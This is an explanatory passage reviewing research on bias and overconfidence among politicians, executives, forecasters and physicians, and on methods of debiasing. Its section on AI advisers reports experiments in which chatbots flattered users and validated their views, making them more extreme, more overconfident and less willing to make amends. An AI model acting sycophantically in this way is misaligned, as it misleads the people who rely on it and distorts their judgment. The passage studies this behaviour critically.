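The political scientist Joshua Kertzer reviewed 162 comparisons from experiments on both the public and "elites", such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups' reactions differed significantly in only 12% of them. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) point out in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that most of the experiments hadn't detectably affected anyone. If a message changes nobody's mind, it can't show whether politicians are easier or harder to persuade than voters.

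Only 30 of the experimental changes had a significant effect on elites, and in 19 of those cases the public reacted differently. That proportion is probably too high, because selecting significant effects also selects those that chance made look large. The experiments also covered many subjects besides bias. The fair reading is that nobody has shown politicians to be generally more biased than the public, but they may still differ in particular situations, such as when they have to defend an opinion.

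### Belief or loyalty

A councillor who wrongly says the public school did better may have misread the table, or she may have read it correctly and given the answer her side would give. Both would be scored the same, but only the misreading could be motivated reasoning.

American researchers have tried to separate belief from party loyalty by paying members of the public for correct answers about politics. Lee and colleagues note that payment reduces the gap between the parties but doesn't reliably make people more accurate. Some people evidently give partisan answers they aren't sure of, and guess differently when money is at stake. The Danish councillors had no such payment to make them drop a partisan answer. They also had little to gain from giving one, since they were answering a researcher's email and not speaking at a council meeting, but politicians may defend their side out of habit.

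In their written arguments, experienced councillors usually cited the satisfaction figures when the figures suited them. When the figures didn't, they more often wrote about something else, such as fairness or staff training. Someone who had honestly misread the table would have had no reason to avoid it, so some of them had probably noticed what it showed. They had been asked which supplier "performs best", and they could tell themselves that satisfaction isn't the same as performance.

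Christensen, Moynihan and three colleagues found the same flexibility in an earlier experiment on schools. Left-wing politicians generally cared less about academic results than about pupils' well-being, but they treated academic results as the more important goal when public schools did better academically. A politician can reasonably hold either view of what schools are for, but switching between them depending on which school has the better academic results is a double standard, even if she reads all the figures correctly.

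## Records of real decisions by executives, forecasters and physicians

The councillors and officials in those experiments lost nothing by misreading a table. Chief executives stake their own money on their judgments, political forecasters can turn out to be publicly wrong, and physicians' prescriptions go to real patients. Researchers can compare these decisions with what happened afterwards, but they have much less control than in an experiment, because neither chief executives nor the doctors whom drug companies take to lunch are chosen at random.

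### Chief executives who kept their stock options

Large companies often pay their chief executives partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. If the fixed price is $10 and the shares rise to $17, an executive can buy a share for $10, sell it at once and keep the $7, or wait in the hope of a higher price. But her salary, her reputation and much of her wealth already depend on the company, so if she dislikes risk, she should take the $7 fairly soon and invest it elsewhere.

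Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, reasoned that executives who wait to exercise their stock options probably expect too much of their own leadership. They studied the chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. By their most cautious measure, 85 of 661 counted as overconfident because they had kept an option until its final year, when the shares were typically worth about three and a half times the option's fixed price.

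"Overconfidence" here means overestimating one's own results, which isn't the same as poor calibration. An executive whose forecast ranges were merely too narrow would underestimate the chance of a big rise in the share price and so have less reason to keep an option.

Malmendier and Tate predict that when executives overestimate the returns on their projects, their investment will rise and fall with the company's cash flow more than other executives' investment does. An executive who overestimates returns by 20% will accept any project that returns more than about 83 cents for each dollar spent, because he expects to get the whole dollar back. If the company has plenty of cash, he will spend too much. If it doesn't, he has to raise money by selling new shares, which he is reluctant to do because he thinks investors undervalue the company.

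The records fit this prediction. Another of the measures classed chief executives as overconfident if they had repeatedly held valuable options past their fifth year. Each extra dollar of cash flow went with about 23 cents more investment under these executives than under the others. The pattern was clearest in companies that depended on selling shares to raise money.

Malmendier and Tate then studied mergers in *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007). The executives who kept options to the end bought at least one other company in 16% of their years in charge, compared with 11% for the rest. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell 0.90% on average when one of these executives was buying, compared with 0.12% when other executives were. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million. These losses reflect only investors' first guess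 about whether the merger will pay.

The executives who held valuable options past the fifth year did better than the stock market only 46% of the time, so most of them would have gained by cashing in and buying an index fund. If they had kept their options because they knew something good about the company that investors didn't, they should have profited from waiting.

Some executives may also buy companies to become more powerful, knowing that shareholders will lose money. Malmendier and Tate point out that such an executive should want as little of her own money in the company as possible. The late holders left theirs in, which suggests they believed in what they were doing. If so, giving executives more shares won't correct the problem, because they already think they are acting in the shareholders' interest.

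Selection is harder to rule out. At Colgate-Palmolive, Keith Crane never held a stock option to the end of its term and made no acquisitions in the four years the records cover. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some to the end and made four acquisitions in eleven years. Comparing two people at the same company removes many differences between companies, but the board may have chosen Mark because it wanted the company to expand. Some economists also argue that managers who take large risks tend to be either promoted or fired. Top executives would then include many overconfident people who had been lucky, even if power and success never made anyone overconfident.

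The records also don't contain the executives' reasoning. A chief executive may overrate his company because he wants to believe that he is a great leader and interprets every report to fit that belief. Or he may expect five more good years because he has just had five. Only the first is motivated reasoning, but his options would look the same in both cases.

*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compares this kind of overconfidence with ability, using reports from a consulting firm that had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs for about four hours each. The candidates who later ran public companies and held their options to the end had scored lower on general ability, analytical skills and openness to criticism than the other future chief executives. But "general ability" was a summary of 28 ratings that included work ethic and calmness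 under pressure, so it is not the same as performance on reasoning tests. The sample was also small, since only 67 candidates became chief executives of public companies and nine of them held their options to the end. The paper also lists reasons other than overconfidence for keeping options, such as delaying a tax bill or following a rule set by the board.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

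Calibration is easier to measure when people state their uncertainty in numbers. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, every quarter from 2001 to 2011. Each executive forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They also gave a low figure, with a 1 in 10 chance that the return would be lower, and a high figure, with a 1 in 10 chance that it would be higher. If the executives were well calibrated, the true return would fall between the two figures 80% of the time.

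The true return fell within the forecast range 36.3% of the time. Even in the calmest part of the period studied, only 59% of the ranges contained it. The average range ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of actual yearly returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points. Ben-David and colleagues describe a study of Japanese chief executives that also found a figure of 36.3%.

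The survey's more than 13,300 forecasts are weaker evidence than that many independent forecasts would be, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same stock market return. A bad year could make nearly all of them wrong at once. In early 2008, none of the 280 finance chiefs gave a range that contained the next year's return. After allowing for these shared errors, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error at 7.8 points, for a margin of error of about 15 points. The shortfall of 44 points is still far too large to be bad luck.

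*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added surveys up to 2017. In the newer surveys, the finance chiefs' ranges contained the true return only 24.0% of the time, which brought the figure for the whole period down to 31.5%. As a group, their forecasts were badly overconfident but unbiased, since the average forecast and the average return were both about 5.0%.

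The finance chiefs eventually learned whether they had been right, and many answered the survey again. After a miss, they widened their next range by about 15%, or 2 points, though it needed to be about three times as wide. They widened it most after the first miss, by 3 points, and by the ninth the researchers could detect no widening. Those who had started out most overconfident adjusted least.

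Boutros and colleagues show that someone who followed the rules of probability would behave roughly this way if she began with far too much faith in her estimate of how much the market varies. She would treat each surprise as a fluke, even if she didn't want any particular return, so motivated reasoning isn't necessary to explain the result.

Skill with numbers didn't seem to help. In one survey, Ben-David and colleagues asked executives how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of the executives said between 19 and 21. Those who were further off gave forecast ranges no narrower than the others did. For forecasts of the next ten years, more educated and older executives were more overconfident. One arithmetic question is a weak measure of numeracy, though, and usually only 5 to 8% of the people invited answered the survey.

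Finance chiefs with narrower ranges also tended to work for companies that invested more and borrowed more. Ben-David and colleagues say they can't tell whether one caused the other. A company with ambitious plans might hire a more confident finance chief.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on 284 of them and roughly 28,000 forecasts. He typically asked them for the probabilities that something, such as a country's economic growth, would increase, decrease or stay about the same.

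On average, the experts' forecasts were about as accurate as giving all three outcomes the same probability, and less accurate than simple formulas that projected recent trends. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own region than well-informed people who specialised in something else. Years of experience and access to secret information also made little difference.

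How the experts thought did make a difference. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between two types, which he named after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, such as the power of free markets, while "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and are more willing to doubt themselves. The foxes were more accurate. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts about their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to make their big idea fit. Experts who often appeared in the media also tended to be less accurate, possibly because journalists prefer people who sound certain.

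Tetlock also tested how the experts responded to being wrong. He asked them beforehand how likely an event would be if their own view of a situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a government is stable. She says that there is a 20% chance of a coup attempt if she is right and a 60% chance if she is wrong. If an attempt follows, her own numbers imply that her confidence should fall to 57%:

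0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.57

When their forecasts proved wrong, many of the experts changed their views much less than their own earlier estimates implied they should, and the hedgehogs changed theirs least. They said they had almost been right, had only got the timing wrong, or had been thwarted by something unforeseeable. They were much less inclined to attribute their successes to luck.

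This comes closer to showing motivated reasoning than anything in the executives' records, because Tetlock compared the experts with a standard they had set themselves. Some of the excuses may have been true, since a good forecast can fail because of a freak event. But freak events should also sometimes make a bad forecast come true, and the experts didn't look nearly as hard for them when their forecasts succeeded. The study provides little evidence about intelligence, because nearly all the experts had postgraduate training and Tetlock didn't set out to compare more and less able ones.

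### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to forecast world events most accurately. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and others recruited thousands of volunteers for a team called the Good Judgment Project. The questions, such as whether a particular leader would still be in office on a given date, had clear answers and deadlines. The volunteers could change their forecasts whenever they liked.

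The tournament used the Brier score, on which lower is better. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so she can't do well by being vague, and one who is often certain and wrong does worse than that.

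Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, compared 743 of the volunteers on 199 questions. Those who did better on a matrix reasoning test were more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2 in magnitude. Political knowledge correlated with accuracy about as strongly, and actively open-minded thinking less so, at about 0.1. Accuracy correlated more strongly with how often people updated their forecasts, at about 0.5, though keen forecasters who update often may also do many other things well.

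The correlation between reasoning scores and forecasting accuracy is weak, but it probably understates the importance of ability because the volunteers were unusually clever and well educated. Ability still clearly helped them to be accurate, though it seemed to help people little when they evaluated evidence on political questions. One likely reason is that a tournament rewards only accuracy. The volunteers had no public reputation to defend and knew that someone would score every forecast. Stanovich thinks people need this sort of prompt before they use their ability to set an opinion aside.

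Each year, the project put the top 2% of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, into teams. If their success had been only luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year, but they stayed well ahead. Working with other good forecasters probably helped too.

A forecaster can be more accurate than others without being less biased, if her random errors are smaller. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) statistically separated bias from random error, or noise. They concluded that superforecasters were more accurate than other volunteers mainly because their forecasts were less noisy, and that teamwork and training in probability also improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. Bias fell too, but this accounted for less of the improvement. Nobody had measured what the volunteers wanted to happen, so their scores can't show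 how much of their bias came from motivated reasoning.

### Forecasts of progress in AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity and about technical progress. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

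| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Better language models improved all four scores together, so the table is better read as showing one large mistake about AI than four separate ones. The superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four results at about 1 in 32,000 only if the results were unrelated. A single mistake is weak evidence of a general bias in how people forecast.

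Both groups also erred in the other direction, overestimating progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. People who worried about AI and climate change might have wished for slow progress in AI and fast progress in green technology, so all of these errors could be wishful thinking. They could also come from an ordinary belief that AI would soon hit obstacles and that green technology would keep getting cheaper.

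Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a group of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue, much as Tetlock had found with his experts. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. Accuracy on these questions had no detectable relation to what people believed about the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, so the scores don't help much in deciding whom to trust about the distant future.

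The institute later asked another panel of AI experts for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of these forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was imminent.

The leaders of AI companies, who had the most money at stake, may have predicted recent AI progress best. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with various groups' predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. The company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

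These leaders profit when investors expect rapid progress, so an observer in 2025 had good reason to suspect them of motivated reasoning, and that suspicion may have been right. But they had also seen models that nobody outside their companies had seen, and people with a motive to exaggerate can still be closer to the truth than people without one. Todd's comparison isn't neutral, because he chose which forecasts to include and had himself argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, although he does judge his own predictions to have been too slow.

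### Physicians and drug companies

Drug companies send sales representatives to doctors' offices, pay for lunches and hire doctors to give talks. In *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), Michael Steinman, Michael Shlipak and Stephen McPhee surveyed 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) at an American university hospital. 61% said that promotion by drug companies didn't influence what they prescribed, but only 16% thought that other physicians were equally unaffected.

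As with the forensic examiners' answers, the gap doesn't prove that any particular resident was wrong, but the survey does show that the residents' principles were a poor guide to what they did. Thirteen thought it inappropriate to accept a conference lunch paid for by a drug company, and 18 thought the same of free pens, yet all of them had accepted the gifts they objected to.

To find out whether promotion affects doctors, researchers have to look at their prescriptions. Since 2013, American companies have had to record their payments to physicians in a public database. Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) matched these records with prescriptions paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, for about 280,000 physicians and four heavily promoted drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Physicians prescribed a drug more often if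 they had received even one meal linked to it. Those who had received a meal linked to nebivolol, a blood pressure drug, had 70% higher odds of prescribing it instead of an alternative.

In 2021, Aaron Mitchell and colleagues systematically reviewed 36 studies in *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* Thirty studies found that payments were associated with more prescribing in every analysis, and the other six had mixed results. Twenty-five found more prescribing with larger or more frequent payments, and nine found that prescribing rose after the payment.

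All of this evidence was observational, and the reviewers judged that 21 of the 36 studies had a serious risk of bias. Sales representatives have reason to visit doctors who already like a drug or have many patients who could use it. Doctors who are curious about a new drug are also more likely to go to a lunch about it. Either would produce the same correlation even if the lunch had no effect. The studies that follow the same doctors over time are more convincing, but even in those, a doctor's interest in a drug might grow just before she accepts the invitation.

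Better evidence that promotion changes prescribing comes from hospitals that restricted visits by sales representatives. Ian Larkin and colleagues (2017) compared doctors at 19 American teaching hospitals, before and after the hospitals adopted such rules, with similar doctors elsewhere. The promoted drugs' share of prescriptions, which had averaged 19.3%, fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Hospitals that adopt these rules may change other policies at the same time, but the result is harder to explain by companies choosing to visit doctors who already like their drugs.

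Drug company payments and meals may affect prescribing without motivated reasoning. A doctor who earns thousands of dollars giving talks for a company has an obvious reason to think well of its drugs, but few doctors would knowingly change a treatment for a $15 lunch. The lunch may make one drug's name easier to remember, or make the doctor feel that she owes the representative a favour. Sometimes she may learn something useful about a good drug, in which case prescribing it more often would be an improvement.

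The residents' survey and the payment records also concern different doctors. Steinman and colleagues didn't examine what the residents prescribed, and the payment database doesn't record whether doctors think promotion affects them. To find out whether the residents who claimed to be unaffected were mistaken, researchers would have to ask a group of doctors whether promotion affects them, vary which of them sales representatives visited, and then compare their prescriptions.

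## Trials of methods for reducing bias

Researchers have tried training people to be less biased, changing the procedures people use to make decisions, and, most recently, changing how AI advisers talk to people. Some of these methods require people to admit that they could use help. A doctor who believes that free lunches don't affect her prescribing has little reason to sign up for a course on bias, but other methods could work even if she is sure she doesn't need help.

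### Training in a single session

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two short courses funded by the intelligence research agency that ran the forecasting tournament. In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh were randomly assigned to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. Both courses covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error, which is attributing someone's behaviour to their character when their situation explains it. Players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions prone to these biases. After each of the game's three levels, they learned how biased their decisions had been and did practice problems.

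Everyone took tests of the three biases before the course and straight after it, and 196 people took them again eight weeks later. The table gives the fall in bias since the first test, as d:

| | Game, same day | Game, eight weeks later | Video, same day | Video, eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
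| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

After eight weeks, overall bias scores were about 35% lower than at the start for people who played the game and 20% lower for those who watched the video. In a second experiment, on anchoring and two other biases, the reductions after twelve weeks were 24% for the game and 19% for the video.

These values of d look very large, but Morewedge and colleagues appear to have divided by the spread of people's individual improvements, which would make the values hard to compare with those for differences between groups. A bigger problem is that everybody got one course or the other, so there was no untrained group to show whether some people improved just because they had seen similar questions before. The results for confirmation bias hint at this. The tests covered six forms of it, three of which the game had taught. Eight weeks later,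 players had improved by 0.24 on the forms they had studied and by 0.65 on the ones they hadn't, although this difference wasn't significant after adjustment for their starting scores. The lesson may have carried over to the forms it hadn't covered, or part of the improvement may have had nothing to do with the lesson.

The evidence for the game's advantage over the video is stronger, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other, though the game also took twice as long. Straight after the session, people who had watched the video were better at recognising and naming the biases, scoring 69 out of 100 compared with the players' 59, but their own bias had fallen less. Finding out that you have just shown confirmation bias seems to help more than being able to define it.

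A much larger body of research supports the same conclusion. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) describes a review in Nature Human Behaviour of 53 studies with 10,941 participants, which found that practice with feedback worked better for students than lessons that only explained what bias is. Overconfidence was among the easier problems to reduce. The finance chiefs barely widened their ranges after years of failed forecasts, but they had to wait a year for each result, while the students benefited from quick, clear feedback.

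In the forecasting tournament, which used real events, the Good Judgment Project gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training in probability, including advice to start from how often similar events had happened before. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than untrained volunteers' in each of four years. Most of that gain probably came from smaller random errors, as Satopää and colleagues found, so it is better evidence that training improves accuracy than that it reduces bias.

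### A test that the students didn't expect

Sceptics of training suspect that people apply it only when they know someone is checking them for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, hid the check in an ordinary business course in Paris. The 290 students signed up to play the game about the missing neighbour at some point in a twenty-day period, but 22 never turned up. In a class with a different teacher, the students also solved the racing case that Heerma van Voss and colleagues later used as a lesson. Nobody told them that the game and the case were connected.

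Each student had to decide whether to race or withdraw. One graph in the case showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed, and on its own it made temperature seem not to matter. A second graph showed the races without a failure. Students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. Of the 108 students who hadn't been trained when they solved the case, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The paper's abstract describes the trained students as 29% less likely to race, but by these figures they were about 19% less likely.

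Students with better grades, higher scores on the business school admission test or higher scores for cognitive reflection were no more likely to get the case right. An hour and a half of practice apparently did help students get it right.

But the students had picked their own training dates, and more careful students may have picked early ones. The trained group scored slightly higher on cognitive reflection, though Sellier and colleagues still found an effect after adjusting for this. They also looked at the 50 students who had trained within a day before or after the case, because these students should have been much alike. Half of those who trained before the case chose to race, compared with 85.7% of those who trained after. With so few students, the true difference could be anywhere from 6 to 54 percentage points.

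So training probably did improve their decisions, but most trained students still made the wrong one. They also had no money or reputation at stake in the race. The bicycle company manager's bonus depends on her battery, and none of these trials shows that a game would make her read the unwelcome report more fairly.

### People with a large blind spot

Training may help least the people who are most confident in their objectivity. Scopelliti and colleagues report in *Bias blind spot* that scores on their 14-item scale predicted how people responded to training and how much they ignored advice. According to Carnegie Mellon University, people with a large blind spot were the most likely to disregard advice from peers or experts and the least likely to learn from the training.

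Ignoring advice isn't always a mistake, since a better judge should give other people's opinions less weight. But the people with large blind spots in this research did no better than others on tests of decision-making, so there is no obvious reason to think they were better judges. Suppose the manager expects 2 faulty batteries in 100 and an equally good colleague expects 6. If their errors are unrelated, both should usually move to about 4, but neither will move if each thinks the other is the biased one.

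People with large blind spots rated themselves further above average at easy things, such as using a computer mouse, but also further below average at hard things, such as juggling. Vanity therefore doesn't fully explain their stubbornness, since a vain person should have claimed to be good at both. They seem to form an impression of themselves and then fail to adjust it for what everyone else is like, just as people who keep their first opinion after hearing a second fail to adjust for the new information.

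People can evidently get better at testing ideas without first admitting that they are biased, so a course needn't begin by persuading them that they are. Among the risk analysts, Heerma van Voss and colleagues found no link between a shrinking blind spot and a fall in confirmation bias. The game did reduce blind-spot scores, and among the Paris students the average was 0.85 for those who had trained and 1.26 for those who hadn't. But anyone who has just learned that people underrate their own bias knows which answer is expected on the questionnaire.

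The school in Paris told its students that the game could improve their "managerial decision making ability", and all but two of 318 volunteered. Fewer might have done so if the school had advertised it as a cure for bias.

### Changing how people decide

Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, distinguish debiasing, which works on the decision-maker, from choice architecture, which changes the setting of the decision. HRreview's *Reducing organisational bias* reports that they drew on 100 experiments.

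Fuel economy labels are a simple example of choice architecture. Many people are surprised that replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves more fuel than going from 34 to 50. Labels in gallons per 100 miles make this clear, because the first change is from 6.25 to 5 and the second is from 2.9 to 2. Drivers don't have to know that they were making a mistake. But someone has to redesign the label, and the new label won't help drivers with any other decision, whereas training can carry over to problems that nobody foresaw. In Bayes Business School's *Research creates framework for mitigating organisational bias*, Fasolo and colleagues recommend choosing a method to suit the decision, the person and the organisation.

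Hiding information is another remedy that doesn't depend on the expert's opinion of herself. The best evidence comes from medicine. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 clinical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others didn't. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds of a good result by 36% on average. A forensic laboratory can keep a suspect's confession from the examiner who compares the fingerprints, though someone has to decide what the examiner needs to know. The manager can't forget her bonus, but she could judge the battery test's methods, including the old charger, before she learns whether the batteries overheated.

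If she has already seen the result, she can ask herself whether she would have objected to the charger if the batteries had passed. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested the effect of asking this kind of question in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), using students with strong views on the death penalty. The students read one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. The researchers told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, but these students still favoured the study they agreed with. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side, and their bias largely disappeared.

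The first group probably thought they were already being objective, so the instruction gave them nothing to do. The second instruction set a specific task that even someone convinced of her own fairness can carry out. The Danish councillors had a different task, defending their answers to an opponent, and it made them more biased. The second instruction could overcorrect, though, since a reader with good grounds for her belief has some reason to distrust a study that contradicts it.

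In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design or analyse a study together. Daniel Kahneman reported in 2010 that people's everyday happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it kept rising. With Barbara Mellers as referee, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and agreed in 2023 that happiness keeps rising with income for most people but levels off among the unhappiest fifth. Neither had to recognise bias in himself, as long as he suspected it in the other and wanted to take part in the analysis. This is one successful example rather than a trial of the method, and researchers who agree to collaborate in this way may be unusually willing to change their minds.

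Companies and professional bodies more often rely on disclosure, which requires advisers to reveal conflicts of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People estimated the value of coins in a jar, seen only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and made worse estimates than people who weren't told of the conflict. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate after giving fair warning, or they may have been making up for the discount they expected. A manager who announces her bonus at the start of a meeting could likewise leave her colleagues with worse judgments.

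### AI advisers that flatter

Millions of people now ask chatbots for second opinions, but chatbots tend to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Some participants chatted with a chatbot instructed to validate their opinions, and others with one instructed to challenge them.

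People rated the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. Both had instructions to take a side, so people were wrong to rate the agreeable one as unbiased, whoever was right about guns. Naive realism predicts this mistake, because an adviser who agrees with you will seem fair. People also preferred the agreeable chatbot, and after talking to it they rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence.

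The effects on participants' opinions were small. In the first experiment, validation from a chatbot made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). An ordinary chatbot without special instructions didn't significantly change how extreme their attitudes were. In the third experiment, which separated praise from facts, one-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made the chat more enjoyable.

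In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 AI models posts about personal quarrels, written by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. Then 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got endorsement were more convinced they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, and many participants called the flattering versions "objective", "fair" or "honest".

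In a related experiment on imaginary quarrels, flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Some participants believed a person had written the reply, and others believed an AI had. The second group trusted the adviser less, but its flattery swayed them just as much. Labelling an adviser as an AI is therefore unlikely to protect anyone from its flattery.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so they can't say how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. It is also unknown who was right in the 800 quarrels, so a person who grew surer of herself may have had good reason to.

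A task with a right answer avoids that problem. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. People guessed, saw another set, and guessed again. When the sets came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. When an ordinary chatbot chose the sets, only 5.9% did, and people's confidence grew about as much as it did with a chatbot instructed to agree. When a chatbot chose sets to contradict each person's guess, 14.1% found the rule, still fewer than with the random list.

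Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a woman guesses that the numbers must be even and go up by two. Say there are 100 possible sets of even numbers, and 10 of them go up by two. If the sets she sees are chosen at random from those that fit the true rule, she has a 1 in 10 chance of seeing 8-10-12 if her guess is right, and a 1 in 100 chance if any even numbers will do. Seeing it should therefore raise her confidence from 50% to 91%. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it matched her guess, she would have seen a set like that either way and has learned nothing. If she mistakes it for independent evidence, her confidence will still rise, even if she has no wish for her guess to be true.

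Warning people that a chatbot might be flattering them should help them avoid false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes simulations in which users who knew about this possibility gradually learned how much the chatbot flattered them. They became convinced of something false much less often than users who didn't know, but it still happened. The simulated users were ideal reasoners, and people may do worse.

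Discussing a decision with a sycophantic chatbot may bring people with opposing leanings closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions to make, picked at random from 30 that economists often study, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected them to move apart.

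The chats brought people's views closer together, which doesn't by itself show that they became less biased, but the chats also made people slightly more accurate on problems with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the chatbot's facts and objections. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, the benefit shrank, but people still ended up no further apart than they would have without the chatbot.

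These results conflict less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice from a chatbot with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also had little reason to prefer one answer to an investment problem, whereas someone describing her own quarrel badly wants to hear that she was right. The manager asking a chatbot about the old charger is more like the person with the quarrel.

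Making a chatbot more candid is technically easy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told one version of a model to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, that version stayed accurate 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the standard version. But when 200 people each discussed public policy with one of four versions, those given the candid one found it less respectful and less satisfying, and trusted it less, than those given the standard one. The candid version was more likely to lower people's confidence but no more likely to change their opinions. People didn't like a more flattering version any better than the standard one, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra flattery made people like the chatbot less. People seem content with about as much agreement as they already get, and few are likely to choose a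 less agreeable adviser if the choice is left to them.

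## Decisions about high-stakes technology

People who make decisions about spacecraft or AI can put far more lives at risk than the bicycle company's manager can. Like her, they often have money, careers and years of work at stake. Their judgment is easier to examine once the outcome is known, as it is for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 but not yet for the development of AI.

### The space shuttle Challenger

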